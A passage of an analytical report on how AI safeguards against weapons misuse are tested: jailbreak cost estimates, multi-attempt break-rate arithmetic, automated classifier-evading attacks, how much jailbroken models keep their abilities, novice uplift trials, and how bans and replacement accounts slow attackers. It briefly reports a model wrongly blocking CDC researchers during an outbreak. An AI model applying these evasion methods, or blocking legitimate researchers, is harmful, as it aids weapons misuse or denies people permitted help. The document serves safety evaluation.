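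The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and tries the attacks in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight questions, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise runs it on about 100 to confirm it is reliable. The cost is roughly the price per query, times the queries spent on each attack, times the number of attacks tried before one passes. FAR.AI raises the estimate if the successful attacks are very similar, because ten versions of one trick are harder to come across than ten different tricks.

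These details change the figures greatly. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24, while the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $206 from a fuller calculation. An attacker who skipped the quick screening would typically pay more than five times as much for Grok and eight times as much for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the cost estimates.

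### What the $14,000 means

FAR.AI could not calculate a cost for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no successful attacks against them. Instead, it used the same 3/n rule that gives an upper limit on the success rate when every human tester fails. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, up to 0.3 per cent of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 could work.

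From this limit, FAR.AI calculates a minimum search cost of about $14,200. The technical report gives the same figure for both models in every field, and for Grok's and Gemini's biological safeguards, where random search also found nothing. The figure therefore depends on the size of the search and cannot be used to tell which of these safeguards is strongest.

An attacker would spend $14,200 on average to find a universal jailbreak if such jailbreaks are as common as the test results allow, though FAR.AI describes this figure as the minimum. At that rate, about one in ten attackers would find one for less than $1,500. If universal jailbreaks are much rarer, the search would cost far more, and if none of the combinations works, it would never succeed.

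### The exception for biology

The launch statement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. The technical report contradicts this, because random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. The cheap attacks that succeeded were in the other four fields. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

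In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave attributes the difference partly to history. Companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year of revision to become reliable. Gleave also thinks the boundary between safe and dangerous questions is clearer in biology. International conventions openly list the chemical warfare agents. The sensitive information is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry.

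The biology result may also be partly due to errors by the grader. FAR.AI's grader scores each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful detail, and an answer must pass on all three. FAR.AI compared the grader's results with the judgements of human red-teamers on 600 answers. The grader wrongly passed 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks, but it missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones, and 33 per cent of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, even an attack that worked on every biology question would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal.

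The misses are probably concentrated in borderline answers, which would explain how ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the same test. FAR.AI argues that the misses do not affect comparisons between models, and in most fields the gap is too large for the misses to matter. But a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyberattacks, where the grader missed only 11 per cent.

### Google's objection

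Google DeepMind replied that the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment. FAR.AI largely agrees, calling its ranking a floor rather than "a clean bill of health". FAR.AI tested only direct requests through each company's programming interface, and did not check whether the answers were correct or whether the company would have noticed the attacker. A fuller assessment could make Google look better if its monitoring is good or if the jailbroken answers are full of mistakes. But it would also include harder attacks, and a system that fails against tricks from public forums is unlikely to do better against harder ones.

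Incompleteness matters more for the models that passed. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July 2026, when Anthropic was still diverting almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Even Gleave's question about how sake ferments was diverted as a biology question. A safeguard this strict is hard to get past, and the leaderboard does not deduct points for blocking harmless questions. Anthropic relaxed the restriction in August, so the biology result applies to a system that customers no longer use.

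### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The company takes its attacks from public red-teaming contests and keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. In November 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had break rates of 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. In a separate contest with 24 models from 16 to 27 November, the rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

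A rate of 1.4 per cent sounds low, but a patient attacker does not stop after one attempt. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For 50 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards, this is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 per cent. The table applies the formula to several of Gray Swan's results.

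| Model and test | Per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, November contest | 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% | Over 99% |

Gemini 4 Neon's biological break rate is about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the gap nearly disappears after 200 attempts. For an attacker with weeks to spare, halving the break rate only doubles the number of attempts needed.

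Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose that 1.4 per cent of attack types always work and the rest never do. Someone who tries 50 different types has a 51 per cent chance of success, as the formula predicts, but someone who rewords one type 50 times has only a 1.4 per cent chance, because a type that fails once always fails. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who learns from refusals.

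Totals that Gray Swan publishes alongside the November contest suggest that success is uneven among red-teamers. Across 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8 per cent per message. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, although anyone who sent 200 messages would almost certainly have done so if every message had had the same chance. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. The successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found something that worked used it repeatedly.

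The formula also gives only the chance of a single success, which is not the same as a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic is right that a non-expert needs dozens of answers to build a weapon, the attacker has to succeed repeatedly. At 1.4 per cent per attempt, each answer takes about 71 attempts on average, so 50 answers would take about 3,600. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might need little more than 50 attempts.

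A person with weeks to spare could make 3,600 attempts. At one a minute they would take 60 hours, and a program could send them much faster. Some of the questions would probably be far harder than average, so the number of attempts needed could be much higher. The attacker would also have to keep an account through thousands of suspicious requests, which depends on how well the company enforces its bans.

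### Why the rankings need not agree

According to Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), researchers at the networking company Cisco obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The highest success rate was 88 per cent, and no model resisted completely. Cisco published the result in July 2026, the same month that FAR.AI reported that none of its own attacks had succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

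These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Cisco counted conversations that led to information, while FAR.AI required one fixed attack to work on three quarters of the questions in a field. Cisco's researchers could also steer a conversation over several turns, whereas FAR.AI sent the same follow-up messages regardless of the model's replies. A system can therefore resist every ready-made attack and still fail against a person who adapts to its answers.

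Measuring failures in different units can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A fails on 3 per cent of attempts, scattered at random over questions and attack types. Model B fails on 1 per cent, but every failure comes from the same attack, which works on any question. B would rank as safer by Gray Swan's measure but less safe by FAR.AI's, because B has a universal jailbreak and A has none.

The best-protected field also differs between tests. In FAR.AI's test, biology was the best protected against random search, but Gray Swan's break rates are higher for biology than for chemistry on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. These models are newer, so the safeguards may have changed, but the questions also differ. A test made up of requests that are clearly not legitimate research will produce lower break rates than one with many borderline questions.

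Testers also differ in which safeguards they include. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers without classifier guards. This is the right test for an attacker who downloads the weights, since they can leave the guards out. The results are less informative about a company that offers the same model online with guards in place.

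FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. Gleave says the organisation tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every field it tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. If the leaderboard had included this model, Grok 4.5 might not have come last.

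SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly tests which biology questions models refuse. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies are adjusting their safeguards. Two careful testers could therefore get different results for a model with the same name because they tested it in different weeks.

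The comparisons still agree on some points. OpenAI's models did better than Google's in both FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests, although the two tests used different versions. FAR.AI's results also match Davies's finding at the UK AI Security Institute that the time needed to break a system varied widely between developers. None of the tests can show that the best systems would withstand an attacker who keeps adapting.

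### When the attacks adapt

FAR.AI excluded automated methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on how the system responds. These methods can work well against strongly defended systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but running them for hundreds of questions on several models would have been too expensive. The tests that produced clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore left out the kind of attack most likely to break them.

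The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in February 2026 that automated search can defeat classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

Thousands of hours of testing without a success therefore show how hard the system was to break for people using the tools of the time, not that an attacker would need thousands of hours. Once a search program exists, an attacker mainly has to get hold of it and have it send the queries, which may not take the rare expertise that building one may require. A developer that relies on a result in human hours needs to say what software the testers had, and to repeat the test when better software appears.

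Gleave estimates that even a determined expert still needs weeks to break the best systems, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Gleave has researched such attacks for a decade and for most of that time believed the problem was unsolvable, but now thinks defenders have the advantage when the attacker needs long, detailed help with a harmful project. This is because the model has to understand the harmful purpose and keep helping for thousands of words, while a monitor that reads its reasoning needs to detect that purpose only once. Gleave makes an exception for dual-use work, especially in cybersecurity, where harmful and ordinary code can look much the same.

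Gleave's estimate is only partly reassuring, because an expert with weeks to spare is one of the attackers this testing is meant to represent. Its importance depends on how many such experts there are and whether they share what they find. Gleave expects working jailbreaks for the strongest systems to become valuable secrets, like undisclosed software flaws.

### Measuring the attacker's costs

Since a patient attacker can usually get through eventually, several researchers have proposed scoring safeguards by how much effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails on the tenth are equally unsafe by a standard success rate. They borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system.

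They measure the total computation an attack uses, including that of the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the grader. They plot the share of successful attacks against this total and find the computation at which half of the attacks have succeeded, which is higher for models that are more resistant to attack.

The tests covered three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the most computationally demanding attack needed about 400 trillion calculations to reach a 50 per cent success rate, while the least demanding needed 23 trillion. The least demanding attack also succeeded more often within ten attempts, at 94 per cent compared with 73 per cent for the most demanding. An attacker would choose the least demanding one, so a developer gains little by making only the more demanding attacks harder. Increasing the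 model's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computation needed for the most demanding attack by 20, but for the least demanding by only 2.8.

In another family of models, Tulu 3, the version from an early stage of safety-relevant training was harder to break than the finished one. The attack that needed the least computation took 52 trillion calculations against the early version and 26 trillion against the finished one. A developer who tested only the early version would overestimate the protection customers get.

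These amounts are tiny, since a modern data-centre chip can perform 23 trillion calculations in a small fraction of a second. The models had no classifier guards, and the attacks stopped after ten queries. For a commercial system, the attacker's largest costs may be skilled labour and replacement accounts, which a count of calculations leaves out. FAR.AI's dollar figures are closer to what an attacker would pay, but also omit labour and bans. The evasion-cost curve that Clymer and colleagues proposed includes both, but it needs human testers and is harder to compare across companies.

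### A floor, a severity scale and a combined score

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards takes a more modest approach. It requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI built the standard from defences that other companies already use and have described publicly, so a developer that fails it can't easily argue that the problem is unsolved.

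FAR.AI does not treat a pass as proof of security, because the standard covers only a fixed list of attacks. FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require a pass when they buy AI systems. Such a requirement could encourage developers to train specifically against the listed attacks, which would improve their scores more than their security. FAR.AI plans to revise the list periodically, which would help if the new attacks differ enough from the old ones.

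Companies may agree on test results but disagree about how serious they are. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, one developer treats it as a top priority and another replies that it is "not on our roadmap". *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a possible remedy from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The framework would rate each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security engineers rate software flaws. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to dismiss a finding without explanation.

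A system could get a perfect security score by refusing everything, so the Artificial Analysis index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless requests about the same subjects, giving refusals more weight. One of its five sets of tests checks whether a system still refuses harmful requests when common attack methods are used. The combined score suits a customer choosing a product, but it does not measure how long an attacker would need, and a model can raise its score by answering more harmless questions without becoming harder to break.

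### Seven recommendations for biology

GovAI makes seven recommendations for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse, most of which call for companies to publish details that a single score leaves out. The first is that developers report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with the share of harmless questions their safeguards wrongly block. Without this false-positive rate, a reader cannot tell a precise safeguard from one that blocks the whole subject. Wrongly blocking requests can also do harm. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

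The second is standard reporting on bypasses. The third is a separate report for each major way of offering a model, since a model's safeguards may vary by platform or customer. For example, every published test of Anthropic's public service could have been accurate while its feedback contractors used the models without the biological classifiers.

Two more recommendations are that developers specify how they will tighten safeguards as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within the same official capability tier, and that they report how they reassess safeguards when new findings appear. The last two are to create access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science, and to add oversight wherever a company relaxes restrictions on the model.

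GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine test results with evidence on access controls and monitoring after release. A level would indicate whether a specific way of offering a model is adequately protected against a specific kind of attacker. This is more useful than a single ranking, because a service might reliably stop a novice with one account but not an expert with automated search tools. But the levels are only a preliminary framework, and companies would have to supply most of the evidence on monitoring.

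## Trials of whether extracted answers help a novice

An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be useless because it is too vague to follow, leaves out a necessary step or contains a mistake. The jailbreak can cause these faults, because the model has to interpret a convoluted or disguised request while it works on the problem. Novices lack the knowledge to spot them reliably. When more than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in 2026, several found that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may miss errors outside their own field.

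Anthropic has tried two ways of testing extracted answers. In one, researchers compare an extracted answer with the one the same model gives without safeguards. In the other, they give people the jailbroken model and see whether it helps them do better at a task.

### Marking an extracted answer

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) identifies two obstacles to judging extracted answers. Telling whether dangerous instructions would work takes expertise, and measuring how much the jailbreak lowered an answer's quality requires an unguarded model's answer for comparison.

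The rubric grading in Anthropic's bounties addresses the second obstacle by counting how many of the details that recur in helpful-only answers also appear in the extracted answer.

The first obstacle remains, because a recurring detail may be a mistake the model keeps making. Counting details also gives trivial ones as much weight as essential ones. An answer could include most of the points and still fail because it lacks the essential one. Half of them might be enough for someone who can look up the rest.

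Anthropic published rubric scores for the eight questions in its February 2025 public challenge. The third column shows the average score for jailbroken answers that passed.

| Question | Pass mark | Jailbroken answers | Helpful-only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
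| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Average | 4.4 | 4.8 | 7.0 |

The jailbroken answers earned about 69 per cent as many points as the helpful-only ones. Anthropic took this as a sign that many jailbreaks weaken the model, but acknowledged that much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores support that explanation, since the jailbroken average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. On question 8 it equals the pass mark, so nearly every passing answer must have scored exactly 5. These averages mostly reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark, and the gap overstates how much the jailbreaks weakened the model.

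A smaller bias in the other direction raises the jailbroken average, because it leaves out every answer that failed. This probably explains why jailbroken answers scored higher than helpful-only ones on question 2. The pass mark for that question was 91 per cent of the helpful-only average, so only answers nearly as good as a typical helpful-only answer counted. The best hint of a real loss in quality is in question 6, where participants scored well above the pass mark but still averaged 3.6 points less than the helpful-only model.

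### Twenty-four novices and one jailbreak

In 2025 Anthropic also gave a working jailbreak to novices. The 24 participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, over two or three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search tools, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. Graders with extensive biosecurity experience marked the plans against a rubric written in advance.

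The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, with no statistically significant difference between them, even though it had three days and the other groups had two. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak greatly weakened the model, but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do.

The helpful-only group makes this a much better test than only comparing a jailbroken model with the internet. If no group had benefited from AI, the jailbreak group's poor result could simply have meant that the task was too hard or the marking too crude. But the unguarded model did help, so something must have stopped the jailbreak group from getting the same benefit.

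The cause may have been technical problems with the models and the tool at the start, rather than the quality of the answers. The jailbreak group had the extra day because of these problems. Anthropic confirmed that the tool could get virology answers and helped anyone who reported errors, but some participants may still have lost time or given up on the tool. An attacker with weeks of access would have longer to learn how to use it.

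Eight people per group is also too few to show that the jailbreak gave no help. In a similar trial, which Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the results. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, with a spread of plus or minus 13 points. Those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63 per cent, with the same spread.

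Suppose that this spread is the standard deviation and that scores in the 24-person trial varied just as much. The standard error of the difference between two groups of eight would be:

13 × √(2/8) = 6.5 points

The difference would have to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. A jailbreak that preserved a third of Opus 4's 38-point benefit would add about 13 points, so a trial of this size would fail to show a significant effect more often than not. The result is good evidence that this jailbreak lost much of the model's benefit, but only weak evidence that none remained.

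All eight people in the group used the same jailbreak, so adding participants would have made that estimate more precise without showing how much other jailbreaks help. Anthropic reported that the jailbreaks from its bounty and other red-teaming mostly produced highly degraded information, "but this has varied", and an attacker would look for the ones that degrade it less.

### The 2.53-fold planning uplift

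The Opus 4 trial also indicates how much a jailbreak could help a malicious user if it preserves the model's abilities. The uplift, which is the assisted group's score divided by the control group's, was 2.53. Anthropic calculated 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for the older Sonnet 3.7. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

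The caution was justified, because the groups were too small to give a precise ratio. With nine people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points, a rough 95 per cent range for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the limit of 2.8.

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a ratio of 2.53 does not mean that the assisted participants were 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic calls written plans a much weaker stand-in for a real attempt, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill. Few outside figures were available for comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

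Before activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also tested the new classifiers on material from one of its own planning trials, and they blocked all of it. A user of the public service would therefore probably need a jailbreak to get this kind of help, which is why the quality of jailbroken answers matters.

### Why stronger models lose less

In 2025, good evidence supported the idea that jailbreaks weaken a model. To measure the loss safely, *The Jailbreak Tax* trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. It then applied eight jailbreaks and counted how many answers were still right. Accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent, though some jailbreaks barely reduced it.

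In May 2026 four Anthropic researchers published a less comforting result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and expert red-teamers, and the rest from published research. The tests were five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, ranging from factual recall to laboratory planning. For every jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the task and kept the best score, much as a careful attacker would. They define the relative loss as:

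1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

The table shows their results averaged over the five tests. Opus 4.6 appears twice because they also tested it at its maximum reasoning length.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
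| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 84% | 76% | 8% |

The least capable model lost a third of its accuracy and the most capable lost a twelfth. Much of the difference comes from jailbreaks that disguise the text of a question. Zhu and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode these questions, whereas the larger models decoded and answered them.

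Guessing makes the weaker models' losses look smaller than they were. The test that needed the most reasoning has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing would still score about 25 per cent. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6 to 39.1 per cent on this test, losing 39 per cent of its total score but 64 per cent of its score above the guessing level. For Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, subtracting the guessing level raises the loss only from 5.5 to 7.6 per cent. The true trend is therefore probably steeper than the table shows.

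Evidence that a jailbreak weakens a model can therefore go out of date even if the jailbreak never changes. When jailbroken, Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in the month it reported the 24-person trial, lost three times as large a share of its accuracy as Opus 4.6 did at maximum reasoning. Even if that share stayed the same, jailbroken models would become more useful as the underlying models improved. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. On these tests, an attacker would therefore get more from the jailbroken Opus 4.6 than from an unguarded version of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already thought worth guarding with its ASL-3 protections.

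Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so their average effect on accuracy matters less than the effect of the few that do. Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had classifier guards. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026 escaped the classifier 92 to 100 per cent of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 per cent. No other jailbreak succeeded so often with so small a loss of accuracy on all three models. The closest got through 84 per cent of the time on two of them and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14 per cent. Some others often got through but reduced accuracy by about a third.

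Across 135 variants of the automated attack, the researchers found practically no relationship between how well an attack fooled the classifier and how much it damaged the model's answers. They advise against counting on jailbreaks to weaken a model in safety cases. Anthropic had relied on this effect in 2025, when it cited "at least somewhat degraded model capabilities" as a further reduction in the risk from public jailbreaks.

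### Long tasks may still suffer

The results are less clear for work that takes many steps. At maximum reasoning, Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 97 to 73 per cent on one of the five tests, which covered planning DNA-cloning work. That test accounted for two thirds of the model's total loss of accuracy. The average loss on the other four tests was under 4 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating subtasks to other agents. It scored 58.6 per cent without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks cut that score by 40 per cent on average, with losses ranging from under 2 per cent to 76 per cent. The automated attack also lowered performance much more here than on the multiple-choice tests, which the researchers attribute to how they adapted it to the task.

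This may help to explain why the 24 novices got so little from their jailbreak, since planning a long procedure is more like the agent's work than like a multiple-choice test. Errors also build up over a long task. Suppose a plan has 18 steps and one mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan is right about 40 per cent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, the whole plan is right about 15 per cent of the time. An attacker can catch some of these errors by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, but this fails if the model keeps making the same mistake.

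The 40 per cent figure is still weak support for a safety argument. Zhu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and the agents followed the instructions to stay in disguise only part of the time. A jailbreak designed for agents might preserve much more of the model's ability. The main results are also limited, because they come from one company's models and depend on the assumption that a jailbreak reduces a model's ability as much on dangerous questions as on harmless ones.

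### What novices do with good answers

The usefulness of even an undamaged answer depends on what the recipient can do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

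The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best work. A novice using a jailbroken model might also get less than it can do, in addition to any drop in performance caused by the jailbreak. But the finding also suggests that an attacker could do better by giving the model the whole task. It is still unclear how much a jailbreak reduces performance on such tasks.

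In the same study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. That is a poor result for the refusal training of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about classifier guards, because only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

Laboratory results are much less dramatic. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no detectable advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many believe.

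In the summer of 2025, a far larger trial gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions each in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The five tasks used harmless materials and represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. This access was close to what a perfect jailbreak would provide, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how much a jailbreak would help a novice.

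Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

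So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Still, a very large benefit for the typical task looks unlikely. A perfect jailbreak of those models would probably have helped people like these somewhat but seldom made the difference between failure and success.

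The trial's records suggest that the models' mistakes were partly responsible. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes when participants needed specific DNA sequences and reagents, and novices could not easily recognise these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, so more skilled users might have had better results.

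Participants in the trial also did not have to equip a laboratory, obtain the materials or connect the separate tasks into one project, as an attacker would. But an attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks.

Newer models are better at the written part of the work. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic asked PhD biologists with no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one contained two fatal errors. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors when working alone.

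These participants were far from novices, so we can't infer from the trial how a beginner would do with the same model. The trial found that in early 2026, even answers given to trained people without safeguards still contained fatal mistakes, though the number was falling. Anthropic has since concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background. Models improve faster than researchers can collect laboratory evidence. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the newest model in their trial was already six months old.

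## Tests of detection, banning and repair

An attacker who needs a model's help for weeks must also avoid detection for that long, which most red-team exercises don't test. Participants in Anthropic's bounties keep their accounts however often they trigger the safeguards, and FAR.AI did not check whether the companies on its leaderboard would have noticed its attacks. Such tests measure how often safeguards block requests, but they give little idea of how likely the developer is to catch the attacker or how soon it could stop a successful jailbreak from working.

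### What a ban costs an attacker

In the design by Clymer and colleagues, testers keep their accounts but lose time for each ban they would have received. Without the penalty, they could rely on crude methods that would quickly get a real attacker banned.

A second team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long a banned person needs to regain access. The hypothetical developer checks its customers' identities, for instance through Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, so a banned person has trouble opening another account and may arouse suspicion by trying. The second team has to repeat its work only when the identity checks change, and existing studies may already contain this measurement.

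The second team must obey the law, so experts have to estimate, rather than measure, how long illegal methods would take. This is the part of the penalty that matters most for a determined attacker, because real attackers do use illegal methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes services that resell access to Claude through thousands of accounts, using false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys.

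### An invented example with ten accounts

Suppose each attempt independently has a 1.4 per cent chance of success, the break rate Gray Swan reported for GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards. Suppose also that the guards flag every failed attempt and the company bans an account after ten flags, a rule invented for this example. An attacker with one account then has about a 13 per cent chance of getting an answer before the ban. With ten accounts, the attacker can make 100 attempts, and the chance rises to about 76 per cent.

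| Ban after | Chance with one account | Chance with ten accounts | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flagged attempts | 13% | 76% | 5 |
| 5 flagged attempts | 7% | 51% | 10 |
| 3 flagged attempts | 4% | 34% | 17 |

A stricter banning rule helps only if accounts are hard to replace. Under the ten-flag rule, the attacker needs between six and seven replacement accounts on average. If each takes ten minutes to open, the bans add a little over an hour to the work. If identity checks raise that to three days, the bans add about 20 days, with the same guards and banning rule. A developer that reports its break rate but not the strength of its identity checks therefore omits much of what determines the delay.

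Strict rules also get innocent users banned. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of those appealed. For the previous six months, it reports reversing 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3 per cent. The totals cover all kinds of violations, including use from countries where the company does not offer its models, so they can't show how accurate its bans for suspected weapons work are. They do suggest that mistakes became more common among the bans users appealed.

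A company can also restrict a suspicious account without closing it, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. A customer flagged by mistake loses less this way, and an attacker who does not know about the flag has less reason to open a new account.

The example leaves out the hardest case, an attacker who gets a finished jailbreak from somebody else. A working jailbreak doesn't set off the real-time guards, so a rule that counts flags can catch someone searching for a jailbreak but not someone using one. An attacker who doesn't have to search may never be flagged.

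### Back within days

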